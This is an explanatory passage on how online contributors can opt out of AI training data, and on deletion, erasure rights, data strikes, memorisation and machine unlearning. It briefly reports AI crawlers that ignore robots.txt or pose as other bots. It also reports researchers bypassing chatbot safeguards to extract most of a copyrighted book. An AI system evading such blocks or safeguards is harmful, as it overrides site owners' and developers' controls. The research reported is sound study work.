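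Naming crawlers one by one works only for crawlers the operator knows about. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, let an operator specify uses instead. A line in robots.txt can allow search and refuse training, whatever the crawler is called. A "noai" tag does something similar for a single page or image. The art site DeviantArt introduced the tag in November 2022 along with an image generator. DeviantArt at first expected artists to opt out, but within a day of their protests it applied the tag to everyone's work by default.

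Ana can't put any of these on iNaturalist or Reddit, because only the operator can edit a site's robots.txt. Even if an operator wanted to help her, the file's rules apply to page addresses rather than authors, so a rule that covered her comment would also cover the observation it appears under and everyone else's comments there. The operator would also have to add a rule for each page she commented on. A robots.txt file applies to only one web host, and sites often store photographs on another. iNaturalist's openly licensed pictures are on Amazon's servers, so a rule on iNaturalist's site would not apply to them.

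The operator may also have its own reasons for blocking crawlers. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to disallow almost every crawler while it sold access to the same posts. A researcher who counted this as an opt-out would record Reddit's commercial policy rather than its users' wishes.

### Who sets the signals

Lawenda measured how often someone other than a website's owner sets its signals. In October 2026 he crawled 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. He collected each site's robots.txt and similar signals, and compared the files with the templates that web companies write for their customers. If a file matched a company's template, the company probably wrote it. A file that matched no other was probably specific to that site.

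The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults set between 15% and 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country.

The highest figure, the Czech rate of 3.82%, came mostly from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Its default template allows search but refuses AI training, and without that template the rate would be 0.84%. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all its shops at once.

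Settings that were on by default reached 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", because a company sets the signal on behalf of its customers. It is still unclear whether such a default counts as the rightholder's own reservation under EU copyright law. If courts decide it does not, most of the Czech opt-outs could lose their legal effect.

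Shoptet and IdoSell, the two platforms with the most important defaults, host shops, so the study provides little evidence about how discussion forums behave. Owners were not asked whether they knew about the default or agreed with it. Of the files that seemed to belong to a single site, 43% looked software-generated, so some of these were not the owner's work either.

The lists, which came from Common Crawl, also covered only 13% to 31% of the registered domains in each country. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler are mostly absent from its records, so the lists left out some of the sites that refuse crawling. To estimate the effect, Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 domains from Slovakia's public register. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, and defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list. The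 other four countries do not publish their registers, so he could not repeat the check there. The method also cannot detect sites that block crawlers at the network level without declaring it in a file.

Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Differences in money and staff may explain part of this gap. Owners of small sites may also want AI search tools to find their sites.

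### How image datasets lose signals

A photograph's owner can refuse in more places than a web page's owner can, and dataset builders can overlook all of them. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl that had been downloaded over two million times by July 2025.

CommonPool contains the web addresses of images, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them. This gives owners a little control. If Ana's bird club takes her photograph off its website, later users of the dataset will get an error, although earlier users keep their copies. Researchers could still download 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest version.

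CommonPool records the address of the image but not the page it appeared on. If the club puts "no AI training" under the photograph, or a noai tag in the page's code, people who download the picture through CommonPool won't see it. A signal that the server sends with the image itself can still reach them. The download tool img2dataset checks for one by default, but users can turn the check off.

Lee and colleagues looked for copyright notices in captions, in text within the pictures and in the hidden data that cameras and editing programs attach to files. They found at least one in 2.55% of the English-language images they could download, and estimated that the full dataset contains about 122 million such images. Few images had notices in more than one of these places, so a developer who checked only captions would miss most of the notices. They also found watermarks on 106 of 955 randomly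 chosen images. Even the best-scoring detector missed about four in ten real watermarks, and only about half of those it reported were real.

They then read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60% of the images from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

The study shows that the dataset's builders collected a great many images despite some visible restriction, and that no single check would have found them all. The numbers do not measure how many people refused AI training. A copyright notice claims ownership, but a photographer who attaches one may still allow reuse. Whoever stores the image sets the terms, and that may be a hosting company rather than the photographer.

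### Whether crawlers obey

Crawlers can technically ignore robots.txt. Common Crawl appears to obey it, and Lawenda's sample of Slovak sites indirectly supports this, since 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's list block its crawler, compared with 0.35% of the sites on the list.

Other crawlers are less reliable. Hutiri and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that bots comply less as the rules become stricter, and that many rarely check robots.txt at all. Some posed as other bots that had wider permission. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, so an independent figure would be better, but the trend is consistent with the academic work.

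In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search firm Perplexity of evading such rules. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, told all crawlers to stay away, and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. It denied wrongdoing and said that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells tools for blocking bots, but its test is simple enough for others to repeat.

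An operator who does not trust crawlers can refuse to send them the page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers on its network. This block works on any bot that Cloudflare recognises, even one that ignores robots.txt, but a well-disguised bot can still get through.

An opt-out rule only affects future crawling, even if the crawler fully complies. If Ana's bird club adds a rule in 2026, a developer can still take her comment from a copy that Common Crawl made in 2019.

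### Removing code from The Stack

The Stack, a collection of source code for training AI models, shows how removal from a named dataset can work. BigCode, a project led by the AI companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, first published it in 2022. The second version, from 2024, contains more than three billion files.

Suppose Ana keeps her script for plotting bird records in a public GitHub repository. She can enter her username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?", which lists any of her repositories in the dataset. If the script is there, she can ask BigCode to remove it. The maintainers check the request and leave her repositories out of the next version. People who download The Stack must agree to update to the latest usable version, so in principle the removal also reaches their copies.

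This is the only one of the four kinds of opt-out that Ana can check herself, because she can look her name up again after the next release. She still has to trust downloaders not to keep old versions, because BigCode can't see copies on private servers.

The effect of an opt-out also depends on when it is made. Before training its StarCoder2 model, BigCode announced its plans and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to opt out. It then removed 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 files, that belonged to 91 users and organisations. Someone who heard about the project in December was too late to opt out of that model, but could still ask for their code to be removed from later versions of the dataset.

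Other people's copies are a harder problem. Suppose another birder copied Ana's script into his own repository, as her licence allowed. Her request covers only the repositories under her username, so his copy can stay in the dataset. Even if BigCode removes duplicates, it could keep his copy.

BigCode could search for matching text and delete every copy it found. But the other birder may have improved the script and want his version included. Ana's licence gave him the right to publish it, and he has as much reason as she does to expect BigCode to respect his choice. A rule that put the original author first would be defensible for an exact copy, but much harder to apply to a 3,000-line program that includes ten of her lines.

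The process also depends on BigCode's openness. A commercial developer that keeps its training data secret gives Ana nothing to search.

### Opt-out or opt-in

The first objection to opt-outs is the work they create for contributors. Hutiri and colleagues argue that nobody can opt out every copy of a work on the web, or opt out of every AI system, and that keeping opt-outs up to date is a burden because the technology constantly changes. Ana would have to deal separately with LinkedIn's setting, LinkedIn's form, Meta's form and The Stack, and still couldn't do anything on Reddit. Contributors also have to learn about each use before they can refuse it, and a platform can ask its members for permission far more easily than they can keep track of what it does.

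Defaults are the other reason to distrust opt-outs. When hardly anyone opts out, users may simply have left the setting as it was, as the gap Lawenda found between 2.1% and at least 60% suggests. The company may wrongly conclude that they are content. Lawenda studied website owners, who manage their settings more actively than most people who post comments, so contributors might be even less likely to change a default. The same evidence should make critics careful about opt-ins. If only 5% of members switched on a setting to allow training, the other 95% would not necessarily be against it.

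Developers object to opt-in mainly because they would lose data, and for small collections the loss is serious. If iNaturalist has 150 photographs of a rare beetle and the people who took half of them never reply to a request for consent, the species falls below the site's minimum of 100 and the classifier can no longer learn it. Under opt-in, a general language model would still have plenty of English text but might have very little in Slovak.

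Opt-outs can also bias the training data. Lawenda cites a 2026 study of news sites with a robots.txt file, in which 60.0% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. If crawlers obey these files, the training data loses a larger share of the reliable reporting than of the misinformation. Developers who object that an opt-in would skew the data should compare it with this bias, not with a complete and balanced copy of the web.

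A platform could also set no default and require each member to answer yes or no. Cloudflare's question to new domains works roughly like this. In 2021 iNaturalist showed new members a box that read "Yes, license my photos and observations so that they can be used by scientists". A similar question about AI would be easy to add, but it would need to distinguish the site's own classifier from a chatbot company's model. Members who have stopped logging in would not see it, so the platform would still need a rule for them.

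The best default probably depends on how far the use is from people's reasons for contributing. That favours an opt-out for iNaturalist's own classifier and an opt-in for an outside company's chatbot. An opt-in means losing some data, but that loss is easier to accept with the chatbot because the company can offer contributors something in return.

### Permission for each use

Hutiri and colleagues want to replace the single yes or no with permission for particular uses. They object that consent to training covers everything anyone later does with the model. Under their proposal, published in April 2026, software would check for permission each time someone asks a model to produce something. Artists would record their conditions in a shared registry, and the software would treat any unregistered work as unavailable.

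Their example is a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. One program would identify the song and the singer, and another would look both up. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own original songs, but not with other people's, so the system would refuse the request and suggest one that she permits. She could change her conditions later or grant permission for a limited time, and the registry would record each use so she could be paid.

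The paper acknowledges several difficulties. A song can have many owners who disagree, and somebody has to run the registry. Users may try to get around the checks. Famous artists would probably benefit most, because people ask for them by name. Some artists oppose generative AI regardless of the conditions they could set.

The reliance on names is a bigger problem for people like Ana. Someone who wants to identify a chiffchaff will ask about the bird without mentioning a person or work, so the proposed software has nothing to look up. Ana's comment may have helped train the model that answers, but the check happens after training and would not detect this.

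Setting conditions could work better for retrieval, because an assistant that fetches Ana's comment could check her conditions before using it. She might allow any assistant to quote her as long as it gave her name and linked to the observation. iNaturalist would need to give each comment a label that software could read, and the assistant's developer would have to agree to check it.

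## What deleting a post or an account removes

Ana could take her comment down instead of putting conditions on it. Hiding the comment keeps most readers from seeing it but leaves it in the platform's database. Deleting it removes it from the site, although copies may survive elsewhere. Closing her account stops her from logging in and, on some platforms, also deletes everything she posted. Anonymising removes her name but leaves her words in place.

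Closing a Reddit account leaves its posts up, so Android Authority warns users to delete their posts first. Nobody can recover a closed account, so Ana couldn't log back in to delete hers.

Removal by a moderator can be incomplete too. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) describes a volunteer who removed rule-breaking posts from his forum and could still see them in his account's comment history. Volunteer curators on iNaturalist could once delete other people's comments. Now they can only hide objectionable comments on observations, and they must give a reason.

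### The rules on four platforms

| Platform | If Ana deletes one contribution | If she closes her account |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (2025) | An observation disappears, along with everyone's identifications and comments on it | Her observations, identifications and comments disappear |
| Reddit (March 2026) | Her words and username disappear, but replies stay | Her posts and comments stay, with "[deleted]" in place of her username |
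| Stack Overflow (May 2024) | She can delete some posts, but not an answer the questioner has accepted | Her posts stay, under a generic username |
| Wikipedia (2025) | She can edit her text out of an article, but the page history keeps it | She cannot delete the account, but she can ask for a new, meaningless username |

iNaturalist removes the most. Its help page on closing an account warns that "All of your content will be deleted", and iNaturalist adds elsewhere that scientists will lose the use of those records.

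Stack Overflow restricts deletion because later readers rely on the answers. An author cannot delete a question that has an upvoted answer. Members with enough reputation points can still read deleted posts, so deleting a post there is closer to hiding it than removing it.

Another reason Wikipedia keeps old text is that its licence requires credit, and the page history records who wrote what. If Ana adds a paragraph about leg colour to the chiffchaff article and another editor cuts it, anyone can still open the earlier version. Administrators can hide a version that reveals something like a phone number, but they don't do this merely because an author has changed her mind.

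### Where the other copies are

When a user deletes an observation from iNaturalist, its page disappears, but the site's backups do not change. iNaturalist's *Update to Our Privacy Policy* (September 2018) said that staff could erase a former member's activity logs on request, but that removing someone's data from every backup would be impractical. Staff kept the backups on an encrypted disk, and only they could read them.

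Once an observation is gone from iNaturalist, any copy at GBIF, the biodiversity clearinghouse, should disappear too, though iNaturalist tells members to allow a few weeks. GBIF takes only "research grade" observations from iNaturalist, which have a date, a place, evidence such as a photograph, and an identification the community has confirmed. A GBIF employee explained in *Observations of cultivated plants on GBIF* that GBIF fetches the full set every seven days and drops whatever iNaturalist has removed.

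But GBIF doesn't erase everything. A user in *Determining if Occurrences Have Been Deleted*, a discussion on GBIF's forum, says the record's old address leads to a "tombstone" page that still shows the raw data from the source. People can no longer find Ana's record by searching, but someone who saved the link might still be able to read where she was that morning.

Researchers who have already downloaded the record receive no notice. GBIF's data has no marker for deleted records, so they have to compare an old download with a new one to find what is missing. GBIF also stores copies of the files people download. *Change to GBIF download retention period* (Blissett, 2018) announced that GBIF would delete new copies after six months unless the user asked for longer, but would keep any file cited in research for as long as possible. Other scientists need the original data to check a published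 result, so Ana's record may survive in a cited file.

Amazon's open dataset has a similar gap. iNaturalist warns in the documentation that the dataset's monthly tables may list photographs that are no longer there. The documentation also shows dated versions of the tables, including one from April 2021, beside the latest. An old table could therefore still give the date and place of an observation whose photograph has gone. Collections built for machine learning hold other copies, and nobody can recall those already on researchers' computers. One such collection, iNat24, has more than five million images, according to *iNaturalist (iNat)* (Endemann, 2025).

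Deleting a post or an account from a site does not delete copies held in web archives. The Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages, considers requests to remove them. But The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl, another web archive, had told publishers it was removing their articles while the articles were still in its archives.

Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users had deleted roughly half of the submissions he examined, mostly within the first day and week. Most of the 30 Reddit users he interviewed were not very worried about copies of deleted posts in archives and datasets, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies with their other activity or identity. Deletion works quite well for preventing that connection, but badly for keeping someone's words out of AI training, because a copy without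 the writer's name is just as useful to a developer.

### The right to erasure

European law gives Ana a claim that does not depend on a delete button. Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data on request if any of these grounds applies:

- It no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal ground.
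- The person successfully objects to processing based on legitimate interest, or objects to direct marketing.
- The organisation has used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- The organisation collected the data from a child through an online service.

If Ana closes her iNaturalist account, the site no longer needs her email address to run the account. Whether it still needs her observations is less clear, because it collected them partly for science and scientists still use them. For the observations, she would do better to object to the site using them than to argue that it no longer needs them, especially if she has a reason such as a threat to her safety.

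The exceptions to the right to erasure cover freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, and legal claims. Another covers archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, but only if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one of only three records of a plant might do that, but deleting one of millions of chiffchaff records hardly could. Even with the rare plant, a researcher could usually do without the observer's name.

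GBIF, based in Copenhagen, relies on legitimate interest to publish observers' names with the place and date. Its *Privacy policy*, last updated in December 2025, says people may have a right to erasure, but adds that GBIF generally deletes published records only when the data publisher asks. For Ana, the publisher is iNaturalist. Going through iNaturalist is sensible, since the record might otherwise return with the next import. But GBIF accepts that it is itself responsible for the data, so it can't refuse a valid request just because it came from Ana rather than from iNaturalist. GBIF also reserves the right to keep data while it still has a legitimate interest in them. That claims too much, because once Ana objects, an ordinary legitimate interest is no longer enough.

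An organisation that erases data must also tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and must name those recipients if the person asks. iNaturalist knows that it sends records to GBIF, but it would struggle to find everyone who downloaded a photograph from Amazon's servers. If an organisation has made the data public, it must take steps that are reasonable given the technology and the cost to inform others using the data that the person wants links and copies erased. The organisation only has to pass on the request, and whether a scraper must then delete its copy depends on Ana's rights against the scraper.

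American law gives people much less power to have public posts deleted. Since 2015, California has let under-18s remove what they posted on a site or app, but a company can comply by hiding the post from other users, and the law does not cover copies that other people have posted.

### Reddit's deletion notices

Reddit handles part of this problem by contract. Its AI licensees must connect to its Compliance API, which, according to PPC Land, automatically notifies them when Ana deletes a comment. A licensee can then delete its stored copy so that its systems can no longer retrieve the comment, but this does not change a model it has already trained.

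The system works only if Ana deletes the comment itself. If she only closes her account, the comment stays public and Reddit has no deletion to report. She also has to trust the companies involved, because the public description of the system comes from Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic and the licensing contracts are private.

An unlicensed scraper gets no notice of deletions because it isn't connected to the system, and Reddit may not know that it exists. In its complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, Reddit says that without formal agreements it "cannot ensure" that third parties respect deletion requests. A scraper's operator could revisit the copied pages and discard any comments that are no longer there, but would have to choose to do so.

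Reddit could reach more copies by publishing a list of deleted comments, but anyone with an old archive could then use the list to find the comments people most wanted to hide. Sending notices only to known companies with a duty of confidence is safer, although it leaves out scrapers.

### The Stack Overflow protest

Stack Overflow users tried to use deletion as a protest. On 6 May 2024 the site and OpenAI announced a partnership, described in OpenAI's *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024). OpenAI would show the site's questions and answers in ChatGPT, with credit to the community, and use them to improve its models. Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to develop its own AI product. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said the site had more than 59 million questions and answers.

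Many contributors were angry that nobody had asked them. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one who wrote, "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one." Stack Overflow limits deletion, so some users replaced their answers with protest messages instead. One user did this to their highest-rated answers and said that within an hour moderators had restored the posts and suspended the account for seven days.

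A screenshot of an email to another user gave the reason that posts "become part of the collective efforts of others" who have contributed to them. ITPro could not confirm that the email came from Stack Overflow, but it matched the site's terms, under which users cannot revoke the permission they have given. In July 2024 Chandrasekar told the Associated Press that the company's response was "that's not acceptable behavior". He described the protesters as a small minority, in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*.

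That comparison understates the protest, because most of those 100 million people only read the site. It would be fairer to compare the protesters with the people who write its answers. Still, if 300 protesters had each removed 100 posts, they would have removed about 0.05% of the collection. They also had little chance of keeping their answers from OpenAI, because the site stores earlier versions of edited posts and had published downloadable copies of its questions and answers since 2009.

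The company had a good argument for restoring the text. Programmers who need the answers have no part in the quarrel with OpenAI, and the open licence allows the site to keep them. Its argument about collective effort is weaker for an answer that one person wrote and nobody edited. The licence lets authors ask for their names to be removed, which would help someone who no longer wants to be associated with the site but not someone who objects to AI training.

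In July 2024 Stack Overflow began requiring people to log in to get the downloadable copies and to agree not to use them to train a large language model. Members objected that the open licence permits this use, and soon posted copies elsewhere. The condition protects the company's ability to sell access but gives contributors no way to withdraw their posts from the sale.

### When other people have worked on a post

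iNaturalist members can delete everything they have posted, but doing so can also affect other members' contributions. Suppose Ana posts an observation of a bird, two people identify it, and one of them, Ben, adds a comment about its song. If Ana deletes the observation, she also deletes Ben's comment and both identifications. If Ben closes his account instead, his identification disappears from Ana's observation, which may then lose its research grade and be dropped from GBIF at the next import.

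Deleting an account can also bring back mistakes. If Ben had corrected someone who called the bird a willow warbler, deleting his account could restore the wrong name. The member who started *Change account deletion functionality to allow account anonymisation* had spent days repairing Australian plant records after one such deletion. The site had left no trace of the missing identifications, so the member first had to work out who had left and which records to check.

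iNaturalist's staff did not at first think this was a serious problem. After a prominent contributor left, David K (2016), in *Questions around deleted accounts*, asked why identifications had to go too. Scott Loarie, who now directs the site, counted 1,840 deleted accounts since January 2011, compared with 279,507 active ones. Of the deleted accounts, 1,273 had no observations, and most of the largest turned out to be duplicates or failed uploads. But he measured the observations that people had removed, while David K was asking about identifications on other people's records. Small totals can also hide local damage. Another member in the discussion estimated that the departure had removed about 10% of Ontario's records.

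The risk is greater because the site depends on a few specialists. The leading identifier of hoverflies in Europe wrote in *Change account deletion functionality to allow account anonymisation* that they had identified more than a fifth of all European hoverflies on the site. The next most active person would need over a decade to replace that work. The identifier had no plans to leave but wanted departing members' identifications to stay active.

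Safety is the best reason for a full right to leave. In *Dealing with Account Deletion*, a member described someone who acquires a stalker and has years of dated locations online. Staff in that thread also defended the right on principle and promised that people would always be able to remove all their content. People may also contribute more freely if they trust that they can leave. Alex Shepard, who worked on the site, warned in the 2016 discussion that collaborative projects struggle if they don't respect contributors' copyright.

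Members who accept iNaturalist's default Creative Commons licence give everyone, including the site, an irrevocable permission, so it is doubtful that nobody gave iNaturalist a perpetual licence, as some members also claim. Copyright would therefore often allow the site to keep a comment or photograph after its author left. The stronger objections to keeping it come from privacy and the site's promises.

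Opponents of mass deletion compare it to a volunteer planting a thousand trees for a nature centre and then ripping them all up. A critic replied that it is more like someone donating saplings for rewilding, only for the charity to turn them into paper pulp. Both comparisons have some force. Ben's help was a gift to Ana, and taking it back hurts her, but he may reasonably feel that the terms of the gift changed when the site found a new use for it.

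Discourse, the software that runs iNaturalist's forum, comes with a rule that limits account deletion to keep conversations intact for readers. According to *Shouldn't users be able to delete their accounts whenever they want?*, new users with no more than two posts can delete their own accounts, while people with many posts can ask staff to remove their names and leave the text. Staff therefore make a decision that people with urgent reasons to leave might not want to entrust to them.

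### Keeping the work without the name

Sites usually compromise by letting people leave but keeping some of their work without their names. iNaturalist's members have disagreed about how to do this. Pseudonymisation would keep all of a departed member's identifications together under a new label such as "user_482". Other members could still judge that person's record, but someone who knew their habits might recognise them. Full anonymisation would put all departed members' contributions under one shared account. This would protect their identities better, but nobody could tell whether a given identification came from an expert or a beginner.

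Both methods have practical problems. Nobody can ask someone who has left to explain an identification, or to reconsider it when scientists split a species. If Ben returned under a new name and identified Ana's bird again, his opinion could count twice. One member therefore suggested showing old identifications without counting them, so that others could at least see what had been there.

The right to erasure under the GDPR covers only personal data, so the site's staff went too far in 2019 when they wrote that laws like it would not let them keep the data of people who wanted to be removed. Ben's identification of someone else's bird as a "chiffchaff" reveals practically nothing about him if it appears under an account shared by thousands of former members. Ana's 800 dated locations could still reveal where she lives, whatever name the site put on them. A good rule would therefore let Ana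 delete her observations completely and let the site keep her identifications of other people's finds without her name. Comments would need more care, since some mention the author's home or health.

iNaturalist has not adopted the compromise. Loarie was open to it in 2016, and staff included it in their plans in 2019. That March they added a screen showing members how much they were about to delete. When members pressed for anonymisation again about five years later, staff replied that they wanted to offer it but did not know when. The July 2026 update from iNaturalist does not mention it.

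Even if the site adopted anonymisation, it would not help a member who leaves because of AI, since their words would still be available for training.

### Deleting together as leverage

Contributors who can't individually keep their comments out of a model might hope to force a company to negotiate by leaving in their thousands at once, which researchers call a data strike. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against film recommendation systems by removing groups of users from a public set of ratings and measuring how much worse the recommendations became. They concluded that strikes could be effective, but that organisers would face hard trade-offs.

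Giving data to a competitor may take fewer people than deleting it. In a 2021 study of what they called conscious data contribution, Vincent and Hecht found that in some simulations 20% of users could bring a small competitor 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance by sharing copies of their data, without having to delete anything.

Language models are harder to starve. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that when data is the main limit, a model's prediction error, or loss, falls slowly as the dataset grows:

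loss ∝ (amount of data)^−0.095

If a strike removes a share *f* of the data at random, the loss is multiplied by (1 − *f*)^−0.095. Removing 10% of the data raises the loss by about 1%, and removing half raises it by about 7%. The exponent varies between models, and a small change in average loss can matter commercially. But a few hundred protesters would make no measurable difference to a general model.

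The formula assumes that the missing text resembles what remains. A strike by most of the people who explain one obscure programming language, or one family of flies, would do more damage to a model's knowledge of that subject than the formula predicts. If developers keep the copies they already hold, though, the strike affects only new material, and the model falls behind gradually as programming languages change and biologists rename species.

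Small groups have more influence if they alter data instead of withdrawing it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) with a model that classified freelancers' skills from their résumés. A very small share of participants could steer the model by changing their résumés in an agreed way. Steering a model is a different aim from making the whole model worse, and participants need to know how the company will use the data. The Stack Overflow protesters had no common pattern because they each wrote their own messages, and moderators restored the posts too soon for a developer to collect the changes.

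A strike on iNaturalist would need very few people. If the leading hoverfly identifier and a handful of colleagues deleted their accounts, they could seriously damage the site's hoverfly records within a day. The people who had asked them for help would lose the identifications, but a company that downloaded the records last year would still have them.

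## Whether a trained model can forget a contribution

A company that downloaded those records may also have trained a model on them. If it later deletes its copy of Ana's comment, the model will work the same as before, because it doesn't use the file when it answers. The comment also has no entry of its own in the weights, since each text slightly changes a very large number of them and later texts change the same ones again. Machine unlearning is the name for methods that try to remove the comment's influence without fully retraining the model.

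### What forgetting could mean

If Ana asks a company to make its model forget her comment, she could be asking for any of these:

- **No reproduction.** The model does not repeat her wording.
- **No knowledge.** The model cannot tell anyone what the comment said.
- **No influence.** The model is the same as one that never trained on the comment.

A model can meet one of these aims and fail the others. If a company trains a new model without Ana's comment, the model will still learn about chiffchaffs' legs from field guides and could produce a sentence much like hers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of Spiderman, whom a model might still draw after a developer had removed every copyrighted picture of him from the training data. A company could also stop its chatbot from quoting Ana while keeping a model that her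 comment helped to train.

Which aim matters depends on why she is asking. If she is worried about copying, she needs the model not to reproduce her words. If she objects to working for an AI company without being asked, only a model uninfluenced by her contributions will do. It would be reasonable to demand that a model retain no information about the hip operation she mentioned, but unreasonable to demand the same for leg colour, which other people have also described.

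Personal facts can be hard to remove because a model may infer them from related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can often recover a fact this way even when it no longer recalls it directly. A model might lose Ana's sentence about the operation but retain her questions about recovery times and flat paths. The paper proposes removing selected supporting facts too, which produced much deeper forgetting in its tests while keeping the model useful.

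### What models memorise

Models do not memorise most of their training text. Researchers usually test for memorisation by taking 100 tokens from a training text, giving the model the first 50 and checking whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. Ana's comment has only 60 tokens, so a tester would have to include some of the surrounding thread.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. An average like this is a poor guide to any particular text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole book collection. But 91% of the first Harry Potter book lay in passages that the model had at least a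 1% chance of continuing word for word, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. A 1% chance is high for an exact match, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have only about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row (0.9^50).

Companies add safeguards to their chatbots to prevent this, with mixed success. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from August and September 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the same Harry Potter book with no safeguards bypassed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4%. Most of the experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

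Harry Potter is an extreme case because so many websites quote it. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition is the best-supported cause of memorisation. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested its effect by inserting texts into training data once, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and leaving others out. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer of them. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies made a Wikipedia passage measurably more predictable, but exact recitation began to increase only at 16. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights needed about 64 exposures before it could recite much of a text.

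Other things being equal, a larger training collection reduces memorisation by diluting each text. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, so a model can forget a text without anyone asking if the text doesn't appear again in training. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorisation generally rises with model size, but that Olmo 3 memorised less than Olmo 2 at the same sizes.

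These results are fairly reassuring for Ana. The Olmo developers repeated their best pages up to seven times, but their training mix was about 59 times as large as the smaller *Hubble* collection, so their model would probably not reproduce her comment verbatim. The risk would be greater if dozens of websites had copied the comment, or if a company fine-tuned a model repeatedly on a few bird forums.

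Exact-match tests can underestimate copying. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Llama 2 70B had less than a 0.1% chance of continuing a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, but a 41% chance of producing a version with at most five small edits. The tests can also count a good guess as memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that as many as 90% of the four-token names that standard tests counted as memorised were good guesses. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "dark legs" after "chiffchaff" may have learned this from any contributor.

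### Retraining the model

The table compares four methods of removal for Ana's comment.

| Method | No reproduction | No knowledge | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Very likely, if no other copy remains in the data | No, because other texts state the fact | Yes |
| Sharded training | As for full retraining | No, for the same reason | Yes, once the affected part has been retrained |
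| Further training of the finished model | Often, but the text can return | Sometimes, usually with damage to related knowledge | No guarantee |
| Output filter | Only for wording the filter recognises | No | No |

The surest way to make a model forget a comment is to retrain it from scratch on a dataset without that comment. Retraining a large language model for each request is far too expensive, but Bogen and colleagues note that a company could collect many requests and handle them in one run.

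Some developers retrain regularly anyway to add new data. Each new release of iNaturalist's species classifier drops deleted photographs without extra work, though its frozen base may still reflect them. Earlier versions keep whatever the photographs contributed to them. The site could make this a proper form of withdrawal by promising a date for the next base and retiring old versions. This is easier for a classifier in the site's own app than for a language model that anyone can download.

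### Sharded training, with an example

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation. A developer divides the training data into separate groups, called shards, and trains one model on each. The finished system combines the models' answers, for example by taking a vote. When someone deletes an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If the developer saved copies of that model during training, it can shorten the work further by restarting from the last copy made before the item was used.

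Suppose iNaturalist distributed its photographs at random among 20 shards. If Ana deletes one photograph, staff have to retrain one model out of 20. With more deletions the saving shrinks. If *S* is the number of shards, a particular shard has a probability of 1 − 1/*S* of escaping one random deletion, and of (1 − 1/*S*)^*k* of escaping *k* of them. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

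*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

| Deletions handled together | Expected shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

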